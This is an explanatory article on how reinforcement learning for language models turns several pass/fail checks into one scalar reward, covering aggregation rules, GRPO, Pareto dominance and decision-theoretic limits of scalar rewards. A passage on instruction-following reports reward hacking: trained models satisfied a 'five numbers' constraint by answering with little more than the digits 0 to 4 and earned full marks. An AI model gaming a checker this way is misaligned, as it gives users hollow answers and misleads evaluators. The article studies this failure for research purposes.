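# Turning the satisfaction of many constraints into one scalar reward

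## From a list of requirements to a single reward

Reinforcement learning trains a system by giving each of its attempts a number, called the reward. The system becomes more likely to repeat attempts that earned high rewards. For large language models, the reward often comes from a program that checks the output, for instance by running generated code against tests or counting the words in an answer. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

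Many tasks have several checks. A coding problem may have dozens of tests, and a single prompt may set a word limit, demand a keyword and forbid commas. The checks produce a list of passes and failures, but the usual training algorithms accept only one number per response, a *scalar reward*, so somebody has to pick a rule that turns the list into that number. The rule matters most for responses that pass some checks and fail others. On a hard task, early in training, that may be every response the model produces.

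### Three programs and three tests

Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021), in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, published a set of 974 short Python problems, each with three tests. One problem asks for a function that decides whether a number is one less than twice its reverse. The number 73 qualifies, because its reverse is 37 and 2 × 37 − 1 = 73. The tests check that the function returns False for 70 and 23 and True for 73.

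Suppose a model writes three bad programs. Program A always returns False, Program B always returns True, and Program C returns True if the number is below 50 and False otherwise. Program A passes the first two tests and fails the third, so its list of results is (1, 1, 0), where 1 is a pass and 0 is a failure. Program B gets (0, 0, 1). Program C is right only on 70, the first test, so it gets (1, 0, 0). Each list is the *verdict vector* of its response, and each test is a *constraint*, a condition that a response either meets or fails.

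An *aggregation rule* is a function from verdict vectors to scalar rewards. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, whose opening example has these same three vectors, set out the common ones. Write $c_k$ for the result on check $k$ and $K$ for the number of checks. The *all-pass reward* multiplies the results together, so that one failure brings the whole product to zero:

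$$r_{\text{all}} = c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_K$$

The *pass-rate reward* is the fraction of checks passed:

$$r_{\text{rate}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} c_k$$

A *weighted sum* attaches a positive weight $w_k$ to each check:

$$r_{w} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k c_k$$

Weighted sums are used in practice. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, trained models on prompts with several formatting constraints and gave each constraint its own weight in the total reward. For code, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, tried weighting tests by difficulty and dividing by the total weight, which keeps the reward between 0 and 1.

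For the three programs the rules give these rewards:

| Program | Verdict vector | All-pass | Pass-rate | Weights 1, 1, 3 | Weights 2, 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (always False) | (1, 1, 0) | 0 | 2/3 | 2 | 3 |
| B (always True) | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1/3 | 3 | 1 |
| C (below 50) | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 2 |

The all-pass rule ties A, B and C. The pass-rate rule puts A first and ties B with C. The weighted sum puts B first if the third test weighs more than the first two together, last if it weighs less than the first, and in the middle for weights in between. One could argue for a heavy third weight because the third test is the only one that a program can't pass by refusing everything, but there are arguments against it too, and the verdicts don't determine which weight is right.

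All of these rules give their highest reward to a program that passes every test. If training could always reach such a program, the differences shown in the table would affect only how it got there. When training stalls among partial solutions, they also affect the final result.

A training algorithm also works on averages over responses. A *policy* is the model seen as a set of probabilities: for each prompt $x$, it assigns a probability to every possible response $y$. Training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to raise the *expected reward*, the average over prompts and over the responses that the policy $\pi_\theta$ would produce:

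$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]$$

Under the all-pass rule, the average reward is the probability of complete success. Under the pass-rate rule, it is the probability of passing each test, averaged across the tests. These objectives can be very different. Suppose programs A and B each pass some of the tests, and every test is passed by exactly one of them. A policy that writes A half the time and B the other half passes each test with probability 1/2, so its expected pass-rate is 1/2, but it never solves the problem. A second policy that writes a correct program half the time and one that crashes the other half has the same expected pass-rate, but it solves the problem half the time. Weighting the tests differently would not separate the two policies, because each test has the same chance of passing under both.

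### What the verdicts establish on their own

Some comparisons need no rule at all. Program A passes everything that program C passes, and one test more. In the standard term, A *Pareto-dominates* C. For responses $i$ and $j$ the definition is

$$y_i \succ y_j \iff c_{ik} \ge c_{jk} \text{ for every } k, \text{ and } c_{ik} > c_{jk} \text{ for at least one } k.$$

Program A passes two tests that program B fails, and B passes one that A fails, so neither dominates the other. They are an *incomparable pair*, and so are B and C. The dominance order on these three programs therefore contains only one comparison, A over C. An order that may leave pairs unranked is called a *partial order*.

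The all-pass rule gives A and C both zero, so it loses the one comparison that the tests support. The pass-rate rule keeps A above C, but it adds two judgements that the tests don't support, that A is better than B and that B and C are worth exactly the same. Any weighted sum with positive weights also ranks A above C, because whenever one response dominates another, the difference between their sums has at least one positive term and no negative ones. But a weighted sum also has to place B somewhere, so in choosing the weights the designer decides how much success on the third test makes up for failure on the others. This is called *compensation*, and the pass-rate rule has it too, with each passed test making up for exactly one failed test.

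A scalar reward cannot represent incomparability by giving incomparable responses equal rewards, as Yamashita and colleagues point out. Suppose response A is better than response C, but neither is comparable to response B. If A and C each receive the same reward as B, they also receive the same reward as each other, and the reward no longer reflects that A is better.

Dominance, too, only compares programs on the checks somebody happened to write. Program A dominates program C, yet A contains no more of the correct algorithm than C does. The only advantage of dominance is that it adds no assumption about how the checks trade off. Adding up the checks does require such an assumption, and decision analysts have worked out when it is justified. Some recent methods train on the dominance order directly. Later sections cover both topics.

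### How a reward becomes an update

The experiments in this field mostly use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO does without that network and compares responses with one another. For each prompt it proceeds as follows:

1. The current policy produces a group of $N$ responses to the same prompt.
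2. The checks run on each response, and the aggregation rule gives each a reward.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each reward.
4. It divides the result by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. The outcome is the response's *advantage*.
5. It changes the model so that responses with a positive advantage become more probable and those with a negative advantage less so. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in a response gets the same advantage.

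In symbols, with a tiny constant $\delta$ that prevents division by zero:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\mathrm{std}(r) + \delta}$$

The original method also caps how much one update can gain from shifting a token's probability and adds a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the overall effect is to make the model's answers more like those marked correct and less like the others.

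If programs A, B and C form one group under the pass-rate rule, their rewards are 2/3, 1/3 and 1/3, with an average of 4/9. Program A gets an advantage of about +1.41, and B and C get −0.71 each. (*OR Else* (2026) notes that the exact values depend on the convention for the standard deviation. Dividing by $N-1$ instead of $N$ gives +1.15 and −0.58, which doesn't change the signs.) The update therefore makes B less likely, with the same advantage as C, although B is the only program in the group that passes the third test. With weights 1, 1 and 3, the advantages become 0 for A, +1.22 for B and −1.22 for C, so the update makes B more likely.

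Adding a correct program to the group only partly fixes this. Under the pass-rate rule, the correct program gets about +1.51, but program A still gets +0.30 because its pass rate of two out of three is above the new average. Under the all-pass rule, the correct program gets +1.73 and the other three get −0.58 each.

If no program in the group is correct, the all-pass rule gives rewards of 0, 0 and 0. Each reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero. The same happens when every program passes everything and the rewards are 1, 1 and 1. *ExTra* (2026) proves formally that equal rewards make the reward-driven part of the GRPO objective constant, so its gradient, the direction in which to move the parameters, is zero. Only the KL penalty remains, if there is one.

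Harsher penalties for failure don't help, because GRPO responds only to relative differences in reward within a group. *Shop-R1* (2025) includes a derivation showing that adding a constant to all rewards, or multiplying them all by a positive number, leaves the advantages unchanged if $\delta$ is ignored. Giving failure a reward of −1 instead of 0 therefore makes no difference.

A group is silent unless it contains both successes and failures. If each response independently has probability $p$ of earning the all-pass reward, the chance that a group of $N$ responses contains both is $1 - (1-p)^N - p^N$, a formula that appears in *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026). With eight responses and a success rate of 5%, only about a third of groups produce any update. At 1%, about one group in thirteen does. Real prompts also vary in difficulty, which makes silent groups more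 common than the average success rate suggests, since very easy prompts tend to produce all successes and very hard ones all failures. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that this variation increases the share of silent groups, and reports that 69% of 800 logged groups of four, from one run with a GRPO variant, gave no signal.

A common response is to discard these groups. *DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, kept sampling prompts until the batch held only groups with both right and wrong answers. Its model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 42 to 50 when this filter was added as the last of several changes. The filter keeps the discarded groups from diluting the batch, but it doesn't recover the information that program A passed a test that program C failed. A pass-rate reward uses that information, but it also ranks A over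 B without justification.

### What the designer values, what the learner gets, what the evaluator counts

So far "reward" has stood in for how good the response is, but the two are different. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the case where the agent maximising the reward also holds the preferences from the more usual case, where a designer holds the preferences and a separate agent receives a signal meant to convey them. The metric, the number used to judge the finished model, can differ from both the preferences and the signal.

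The reward may differ from the value on purpose. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, reviewed 19 publications on self-driving cars and judged that 13 of them had added hints about how to drive to the reward, such as a penalty for changing lanes. This practice, called *reward shaping*, can speed up learning, but it can also change which behaviour scores highest without anyone noticing. Knox and colleagues advise designers to define the true reward and the shaping reward separately and to report both. By that standard, how to classify the pass-rate reward depends on what the designer values. It is a shaping reward for a designer who has no use for a program that fails any test, but it may be close to the true reward for one who would gladly take an answer that meets four formatting requests out of five.

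*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which value, reward and metric all differ. Models in five configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, were trained with the share of constraints met as the reward. The metric was stricter, counting the percentage of test prompts on which a response met every constraint, and it rose from 26.98 to 44.93 on average. Users would presumably value a good answer that also obeys the constraints, but on this the score from a language model acting as judge fell from 4.51 to 2.96 on a scale of 1 to 10. The constraints themselves can't explain the drop, because the models faced them before training too. The judge's score is only another proxy, but one example shows the failure clearly. A model that had to include exactly five numbers in its explanation answered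 with little more than the digits 0 to 4, and the checker gave it full marks. No aggregation rule could have caught this, because answering the question was not one of the listed constraints.

Pyatkin and colleagues had seen a milder version of this problem a year earlier. Their training raised one model's score on IFEval, a benchmark of checkable instructions, from 81.1 to 92.2, but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of general answer quality, from 33.5 to 21.3. They suggested adding a second reward for quality.

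Metrics for multi-constraint tasks come in a strict and a lenient form. Zhou, Lu and colleagues introduced IFEval in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) and reported both the percentage of prompts on which a model followed every instruction and the percentage of individual instructions it followed. These metrics use the all-pass and pass-rate formulas, which Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) note in *ScopeIF* are also common as training rewards. The two scores can differ widely. On Wen and colleagues' test set, which averages about five constraints per prompt, Seed-2.0-Pro satisfied 69.5% of constraints but met every constraint on only 21.8% of prompts. Work on code adds another variant, pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ programs passes every test. It credits a model for variety, which neither reward does when it scores one response at a time.

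A high average can also hide a persistent failure. Yamashita and colleagues trained a small program-writing policy on a version of FizzBuzz, a beginner's exercise in which a program prints "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11, "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both, and otherwise the number itself. Each input from 1 to 60 was one test. After 153,600 sampled programs, the policy trained using GRPO with the pass-rate reward passed 98.07% of the tests on average, but its probability of passing the test for 33 was 0.03%. The only multiple of both numbers in that range is 33, so a program that gets only the "FizzBuzz" case wrong still passes 59 of the 60 tests, or 98.3%.

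## Whether one number can represent the preference at all

Stating what a designer wants as a scalar reward assumes that there is some number whose average rises exactly when the designer would say the model has improved. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out the conditions a preference must meet for such a number to exist. Their theorem is about *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over outcomes. It applies to training because, for any given prompt, a policy is a lottery over responses.

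### The four axioms

Write $P \succeq Q$ if lottery $P$ is at least as good as lottery $Q$, $P \sim Q$ if each is at least as good as the other, and $P \succ Q$ if $P$ is at least as good as $Q$ but not the other way round. In the form that Bowling and colleagues use, the axioms are:

- *Completeness*: for any $P$ and $Q$, either $P \succeq Q$ or $Q \succeq P$, or both.
- *Transitivity*: if $P \succeq Q$ and $Q \succeq R$, then $P \succeq R$.
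- *Independence*: mixing $P$ and $Q$ with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better. For any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, $P \succeq Q$ exactly when $pP + (1-p)R \succeq pQ + (1-p)R$.
- *Continuity*: if $P \succeq Q \succeq R$, some probability $p$ makes the mixture $pP + (1-p)R$ exactly as good as $Q$.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies all four if and only if there is a function $u$, called a utility function, that gives each outcome a number such that

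$$P \succeq Q \iff \mathbb{E}_P[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[u].$$

The preference determines $u$ except for adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number. Abel and Ho (2026) conclude in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that a reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Rewards get their meaning from the preference they represent, and two different sets of numbers can represent the same preference.

The proof also shows how to find $u$. The worst outcome gets utility 0 and the best gets 1. The utility of any outcome in between is the probability $p$ at which the designer would be indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst otherwise.

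We can then read a reward as a claim about what someone would choose. Program A, which always returns False, has a pass-rate reward of 2/3. If that is its true utility, the designer would be indifferent between program A and a gamble with a 2/3 chance of a correct program and a 1/3 chance of one that fails every test. The all-pass reward of 0 implies that the designer would give up program A for any chance of a correct program, however small. For code that someone intends to run, the second claim is much more believable.

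### Ties and gaps

Completeness allows indifference between two options but rules out a *preferential gap*, which is having no view about how they compare. The two are easy to confuse because in both cases a person doesn't say either option is better. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes them with two examples. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten one-dollar bills will prefer one as soon as it holds eleven. Someone who can't choose between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album because of a preferential gap may still be unable to choose when the egg comes with a dollar.

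This is the small-improvement test, which assumes transitivity. If the egg and the album were tied, and the egg with a dollar beats the egg alone, then the egg with a dollar would also have to beat the album. If it doesn't, the egg and the album weren't tied. Programs B and C also fail this test for a tie, because program A improves on C but still doesn't dominate B.

The designer's own preference may be complete even where the dominance order has a gap. The dominance order contains only what the tests establish, and the designer may know that the third test matters most without having told anybody. *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy* (2016) discusses a harder case, in which a person comparing a career in law with one as a clarinettist is unwilling to judge either at least as preferred as the other. The two standard readings are that the person's preference is incomplete, or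 that it is indeterminate, so that no fact settles which ranking the person has. The small-improvement test can't distinguish between these readings, and a person who has a complete ranking but can't yet tell what it is might give the same answers.

The usual way of collecting human preferences hides the difference between alternatives a person values equally and alternatives they can't compare. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that annotators must always pick one of two alternatives, even when they can't compare them, and that this can make a fully rational person look only partly rational. The Bradley-Terry model, the standard statistical model for such data, doesn't allow for incomparable alternatives either. It sets the probability of choosing one alternative over another to a sigmoid (an S-shaped function) of their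 difference in utility, as *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) explains, so an even split means equal utility.

Forced choices can still contain evidence of a gap. Suppose annotators split evenly between B and C, and between B and A, but nearly all of them prefer A to C. The even splits require all three utilities to be equal, but the third result requires A's utility to be well above C's, so no assignment of utilities fits. Someone has to look for this pattern, because a fitting procedure will return the closest fit even when it is a poor one.

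### Utility without completeness

Dropping completeness doesn't mean giving up numbers. Robert Aumann showed in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962) that, for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, a preference that satisfies transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity still has a utility function with

$$P \succ Q \implies \mathbb{E}_P[u] > \mathbb{E}_Q[u].$$

Tied lotteries also get equal numbers. But if $P$ has a higher number than $Q$, $P$ may be better or the two may be unranked, and we can't tell which from $u$ alone.

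The pass-rate reward is a one-way utility for the dominance order, and so is every weighted sum with positive weights. A reader cannot tell from the pass rates (2/3 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/3 for C) that the tests support A's lead over C but not over B. The all-pass reward is not a one-way utility for this order, because it ties A with C even though A dominates C.

A one-way utility $u$ is good enough for some purposes. If a policy maximises average $u$, the designer strictly prefers no other available policy, since a preferred policy would have a higher average. But the choice of $u$ determines which of the unranked policies a learner ends up with if it reaches the maximum. A learner that compares responses during training, as GRPO does, also acts on all the comparisons that $u$ adds between responses the designer left unranked.

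Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok found a representation that keeps the gaps, in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004). They proved that a transitive preference satisfies independence and a suitable form of continuity if and only if there is a set $\mathcal{U}$ of utility functions such that

$$P \succeq Q \iff \mathbb{E}_P[u] \ge \mathbb{E}_Q[u] \text{ for every } u \in \mathcal{U}.$$

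The set ranks $P$ and $Q$ if all its functions order them the same way. If one function scores $P$ higher and another scores $Q$ higher, the pair is unranked.

With three tests, the simplest set has three functions, one for the result on each test. One policy is then at least as good as another if it is at least as likely to pass each test. The policy that alternates between programs A and B therefore ties with the one that is fully correct half the time and crashes otherwise, just as it did under the pass-rate reward. A designer who finds this absurd can add the all-pass result as a fourth function, without specifying how much complete success matters. The sometimes-correct policy scores 1/2 on this function and the alternating policy scores 0, so the sometimes-correct policy now ranks higher, while programs A and B remain unranked relative to each other.

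What the set doesn't supply is a single quantity to maximise, and that is what algorithms for vector rewards have to work around.

### The money pump

Some decision theorists hold that a rational agent can't have gaps in its preferences. Their argument is a *money pump*, in which an agent accepts a series of trades that leave it with less money and nothing in return. According to *There are no coherence theorems*, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the version for incomplete preferences in 1997.

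Suppose someone owns the egg and a dollar, and has a gap between the album and the egg, with or without the dollar. A trader offers the album in return for the egg and the dollar. Then the trader offers the egg, without the dollar, in return for the album. At neither point does the owner prefer what they have, so they may accept both trades, and then they have lost a dollar. Turning this into an argument takes several premises:

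1. A gap survives some small loss. The egg without the dollar is still unranked against the album.
2. The owner knows both offers in advance. Otherwise the loss might be due to ignorance.
3. It is irrational to make a series of choices that ends in something worse than what one could have kept for free.
4. If a series of choices is irrational, and the beliefs and preferences behind it are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
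5. Whether a choice is rational depends only on the options still open. The second trade is therefore blameless, because the egg with the dollar is no longer on offer.
6. Whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the person in fact goes on to do.

Premises 3 to 5 imply that the fault lies in the first trade. Premise 6 then implies that the first trade is irrational even for an owner who would have stopped at the album. This falls short of establishing completeness, because it requires the owner to be cautious about the first trade but doesn't rank the egg against the album. A defender of completeness has to add that a preference requiring such caution is itself defective. The owner's preferences also don't compel them to make both trades. If they stop after the first, the trader has only swapped an album for an egg and a dollar.

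The essay's reply is that an agent can follow a simple policy of never choosing an option strictly worse than one it has already turned down. An owner who follows this policy may take the album but will then refuse the egg without the dollar. The policy blocks every money pump for completeness. The essay also shows that the policy never makes the agent act against a preference, assuming that strict preferences are transitive and the agent knows the offers and can predict its own later choices. Such an agent goes on to a second choice only if at least one option there is no worse than anything it is giving up. To make the agent act against a preference, the policy would have to rule out option $Y$, because $Y$ is worse than some $X$ that the agent turned down, and leave only $Z$, which is worse than $Y$. But by transitivity $Z$ would also be worse than $X$, so both options would be worse than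 something the agent gave up, and it would not have gone on to that choice.

The disagreement is about premise 5. Its defenders say that the forgone dollar is a sunk cost and should not affect the second trade, but according to the reply, it should. This dispute is serious for a theory of rational choice, but it matters less to someone designing a system, who can simply build the policy in. The money pump gives such a person little reason to invent a ranking of program B against program C. However, the policy requires memory, because the agent has to know what it turned down earlier, and in most reinforcement learning the rewards don't depend on the past.

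### Goals that unfold over time

A program or an essay is a single response, which a checker can read as a whole. An agent that drives a car acts many times, and the usual model of its situation is a *Markov decision process*. At each step the agent is in some state and takes an action, and the two together determine the probabilities of the next state. A *Markov reward* is a number that depends only on the latest step. The agent maximises the expected *return*, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less:

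$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t$$

Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be well thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Several theorems proved since 2021 give conditions under which it holds.

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), Abel, Dabney and colleagues asked whether a designer can always convey a task through a Markov reward. They defined a task in three ways: as a set of acceptable policies, as a partial order on policies, and as a partial order on trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions. For each definition, they proved that some finite environment has a task that no Markov reward conveys. They considered only deterministic policies and rewards, took the discount factor as given, and judged policies by expected return from the starting state.

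The main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that take a different action in each state. Suppose both of these policies earn the highest return. Then both actions are optimal in the first state, whatever the agent does in the second, because the reward in the second state doesn't depend on what happened in the first. Both actions are optimal in the second state for the same reason. The two policies that repeat one action in both states are therefore also optimal, even though the designer wanted to exclude them. This kind of reward also can't express the instruction to keep moving in one direction on a grid, no matter which, for a similar reason.

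The obstacle here is the reward's lack of memory, not incompleteness. Abel and colleagues required the reward to respect only the comparisons that the designer states and left the other pairs free, much as a one-way utility does. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves that Markov rewards can't produce an ordering of this same shape but that reward machines, which add a small memory to the reward, can. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can also produce it, although it fails on another ordering that Markov rewards can produce.

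Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no matching reward. The share with a matching reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Abel and colleagues also gave an efficient algorithm that, for a known environment, either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists.

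Bowling and colleagues replaced the counterexamples with an exact condition. They took a goal to be a preference over lotteries of finite histories, and counted one policy as at least as good as another if, from some length onwards, the histories it produces are always at least as good. They also let the discount vary from step to step. On these assumptions a Markov reward represents the goal if and only if the preference satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and a fifth, *temporal γ-indifference*. Writing $t \cdot P$ for a first step $t$ followed by the lottery $P$, the fifth axiom amounts to

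$$u(t \cdot P) - u(t \cdot Q) = \gamma(t)\,[\,u(P) - u(Q)\,], \qquad 0 \le \gamma(t) \le 1.$$

An earlier step can weaken a preference about what follows but must not reverse it. The two-state task breaks this rule because the designer wants action 2 after action 1 and action 1 after action 2.

The proof also separates two properties that the term "scalar reward" tends to cover together: being a single number and depending only on the latest step. The four original axioms already guarantee a scalar reward if it may depend on the whole history, because the reward at each step can be the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. The fifth axiom is needed for the reward to depend on the latest step alone. A checker that reads a complete response before scoring it has access to the whole history, so the axioms that matter for that kind of training are the original four,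 which include completeness.

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals under which any two options can be compared, a property called completeness. It recommends keeping other ways of expressing goals in view, but doesn't propose abandoning reward. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that evolved creatures violate completeness. It reasons that grass and grasshoppers live in different niches, so there is no fact about which is better, and no scalar reward can represent the goal of such agents. The premise is plausible, but it concerns a ranking of species and doesn't show that any one organism or designer has gaps in its preferences. Even where a preference has gaps, Aumann's theorem still allows a scalar that respects every comparison the preference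 does make.

### Complete preferences that no reward captures

Some preferences rank every pair of policies, yet no scalar reward represents them. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) studied rankings of policies by their expected returns $J_1, \dots, J_k$ under several reward functions. They proved that if any Markov reward reproduces the whole ranking, in the same environment and with the same discount, then a weighted sum of the original rewards does too. Apart from degenerate cases, no Markov reward can therefore rank policies by the lowest of their expected returns, by the number of returns that reach a threshold, or by the second return subject to a minimum on the first.

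The programs show why the first of these fails. Suppose a designer judges a policy by the test it is least likely to pass. A policy that always writes program A scores 0, because A never passes the third test. Always writing B also scores 0. A policy that flips a coin between them passes each test with probability 1/2 and scores 1/2, so the designer prefers it to both. But under any scalar reward, the coin-flipping policy earns the average of the rewards for A and B, which can't exceed both. Memory wouldn't help, because the preference violates independence.

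The all-pass reward is also a scalar reward, although it is not a weighted sum of the tests. It combines the test results within each response, then averages across responses. Skalse and Abate's theorem covers objectives that average each test across responses first, then combine the averages. The two policies that each pass each test half the time have the same per-test averages, so such an objective scores them equally, but their average all-pass rewards differ.

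The answer also depends on whether expressing a task means ranking all policies correctly or only making the right one optimal. Skalse and Abate show that every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. They still require the full ranking, because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, and the reward then has to rank the imperfect ones correctly. A model whose programs all fail some test is in this situation, so the stronger requirement is the relevant one here.

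A Markov reward also can't always express a designer's attitude to risk. A designer might prefer a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble has the higher average. Decision theorists usually represent such a preference by applying a curved function to the payoffs, but Skalse and Abate proved that a Markov reward can't do the same for returns. If two Markov rewards rank all possible trajectories identically, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one return is a rescaled and shifted copy of the other. Tree-shaped environments, in which only one path leads to each state, are an exception. A language model writing a response is in such an environment if the state is the text so far, so the result matters much more for robots than for graders of finished text.

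Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, found another obstacle, which appears when objectives discount the future at different rates. In his example an agent chooses every day between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 with a discount factor of 0.9. Adding the two values gives:

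| Plan | Total value |
|---|---|
| Play forever | 1.00 |
| Work forever | 3.00 |
| Play one day, then work forever | 3.20 |
| Play two days, then work forever | 3.18 |

The agent's best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But tomorrow it faces the same table, so it plays again and ends up with the worst plan of the four.

Pitis proved a general version of this conflict. He required each objective and the combined preference to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms and *dynamic consistency*, meaning that today's preference about tomorrow's actions matches tomorrow's. He also required the combined preference to be indifferent between two options whenever every objective is, to give every objective some influence, and to exist for any set of objectives. If there are at least three policies, none of them a mixture of the other two, no combined preference meets all these conditions.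 The conflict disappears when the objectives share the same discount factor.

The problem also disappears if the weights can depend on the past. At every step, Pitis multiplies each objective's weight by that objective's own discount factor. After one day of play, the weight on play has fallen to 0.5 and the weight on work to 0.9. Starting work is now worth 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70. Playing one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent goes to work as planned. The reward is still a scalar, but computing it requires remembering one number per objective.

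### The dispute over "reward is enough"

*Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton, proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. This proposal concerns the abilities that come from pursuing goals, whereas the reward hypothesis concerns the goals one can state, but both use a scalar reward. Silver and colleagues held that a scalar can combine several objectives by weighting them, balance the present against the future, and express a preference for or against risk. They regarded multi-objective learning as a collection of special cases.

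Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that a scalar reward is a special case of a vector reward, with only one component. They argued that linear weighting limits which solutions an agent can find, and that no scalar can represent a *lexicographic* order, in which the first objective always takes priority and the second only breaks ties. An agent that learns about each component separately can also adapt quickly when its priorities change, and can explain which trade-off it made. They also cited animals, which pursue food, water and company without any evident overall reward signal in the brain.

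The later theorems settle parts of this question. Silver and colleagues were right about weighted combinations. Pitis shows that a scalar reward can handle trade-offs over time if the objectives share a discount factor or if the reward can depend on the past, but otherwise conflicts with his axioms. Silver and colleagues' claim about risk needs a similar qualification, because a reward that depends on the history can express risk aversion but a Markov reward generally can't.

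Vamplew and colleagues were right that one scalar reward can't represent lexicographic orders, which violate continuity. Suppose passing the first test takes absolute priority over passing the second, and a designer gives the tests weights of 100 and 1. A policy that is 0.1 percentage points more likely than its rival to pass the first test gains 0.1. If the rival always passes the second test and the first policy never does, the rival gains 1 and scores higher, despite being worse on the first test. With a larger weight on the first test, the same error occurs at a smaller difference in probability. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) builds on Melvin Hausner's 1950s result that, without continuity, utilities become lexicographically ordered vectors. It identifies a simple condition under which a preference needs two dimensions, and characterises the vector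 rewards that result when preferences don't depend on the past.

Vectors also let designers express more goals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that for any set of deterministic policies, some vector of Markov rewards characterises it, whereas scalar rewards can characterise only some sets. Bowling and colleagues answer that expressing these extra goals means giving up at least one of their axioms. That is true, but it counts against vectors only for someone who thinks every reasonable goal satisfies the axioms. Vamplew and colleagues' argument from generality also has a gap, because a vector doesn't determine which policy to choose until someone supplies a rule for trading off its components.

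The argument from animals is weaker than the mathematical ones. Vamplew and colleagues observe that food is worth more to a hungry animal, and take this as evidence against a single objective. But a scalar reward can also give food more value when the animal is hungry, provided the state includes its hunger. They also grant that evolution, which on their account optimises only for reproductive fitness, produced creatures with many drives, and that an artificial agent might likewise develop internal objectives. Their case for vectors is then partly practical, since designing an agent with several objectives is easier than hoping an agent will develop them. The theorems can't settle that, because they concern which preferences a reward can express, and Abel and colleagues explicitly set aside how the reward affects learning.

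## When adding up satisfied requirements is justified

A designer whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms has a utility function, but that function need not be a sum. Ten constraints allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 verdict vectors, and the function could give each an unrelated number, whereas a weighted sum needs only ten numbers. Ten are enough only if the designer's preferences meet further conditions, which decision analysts call independence conditions. Some of these cover only choices between certain outcomes. Because training maximises an average, the preferences must meet the more demanding conditions that cover lotteries.

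### Ranking outcomes that are certain

*Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes* (Keeney, 1976) defines *preferential independence*, the usual condition for choices without risk. A set of attributes is preferentially independent of the others if the designer ranks outcomes that differ only in that set the same way, whatever the fixed levels of the others. An attribute can be a quantity, such as running time, or a pass/fail constraint.

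Bergstrom's *Lecture Notes on Separable Preferences* gives an example in which the condition fails. A commuter prefers a car to a bicycle when she has ten gallons of petrol, but prefers the bicycle when she has none. No sum of separate values for the car, the bicycle and the petrol can represent these preferences, because the car would have to be worth more than the bicycle in one case and less in the other.

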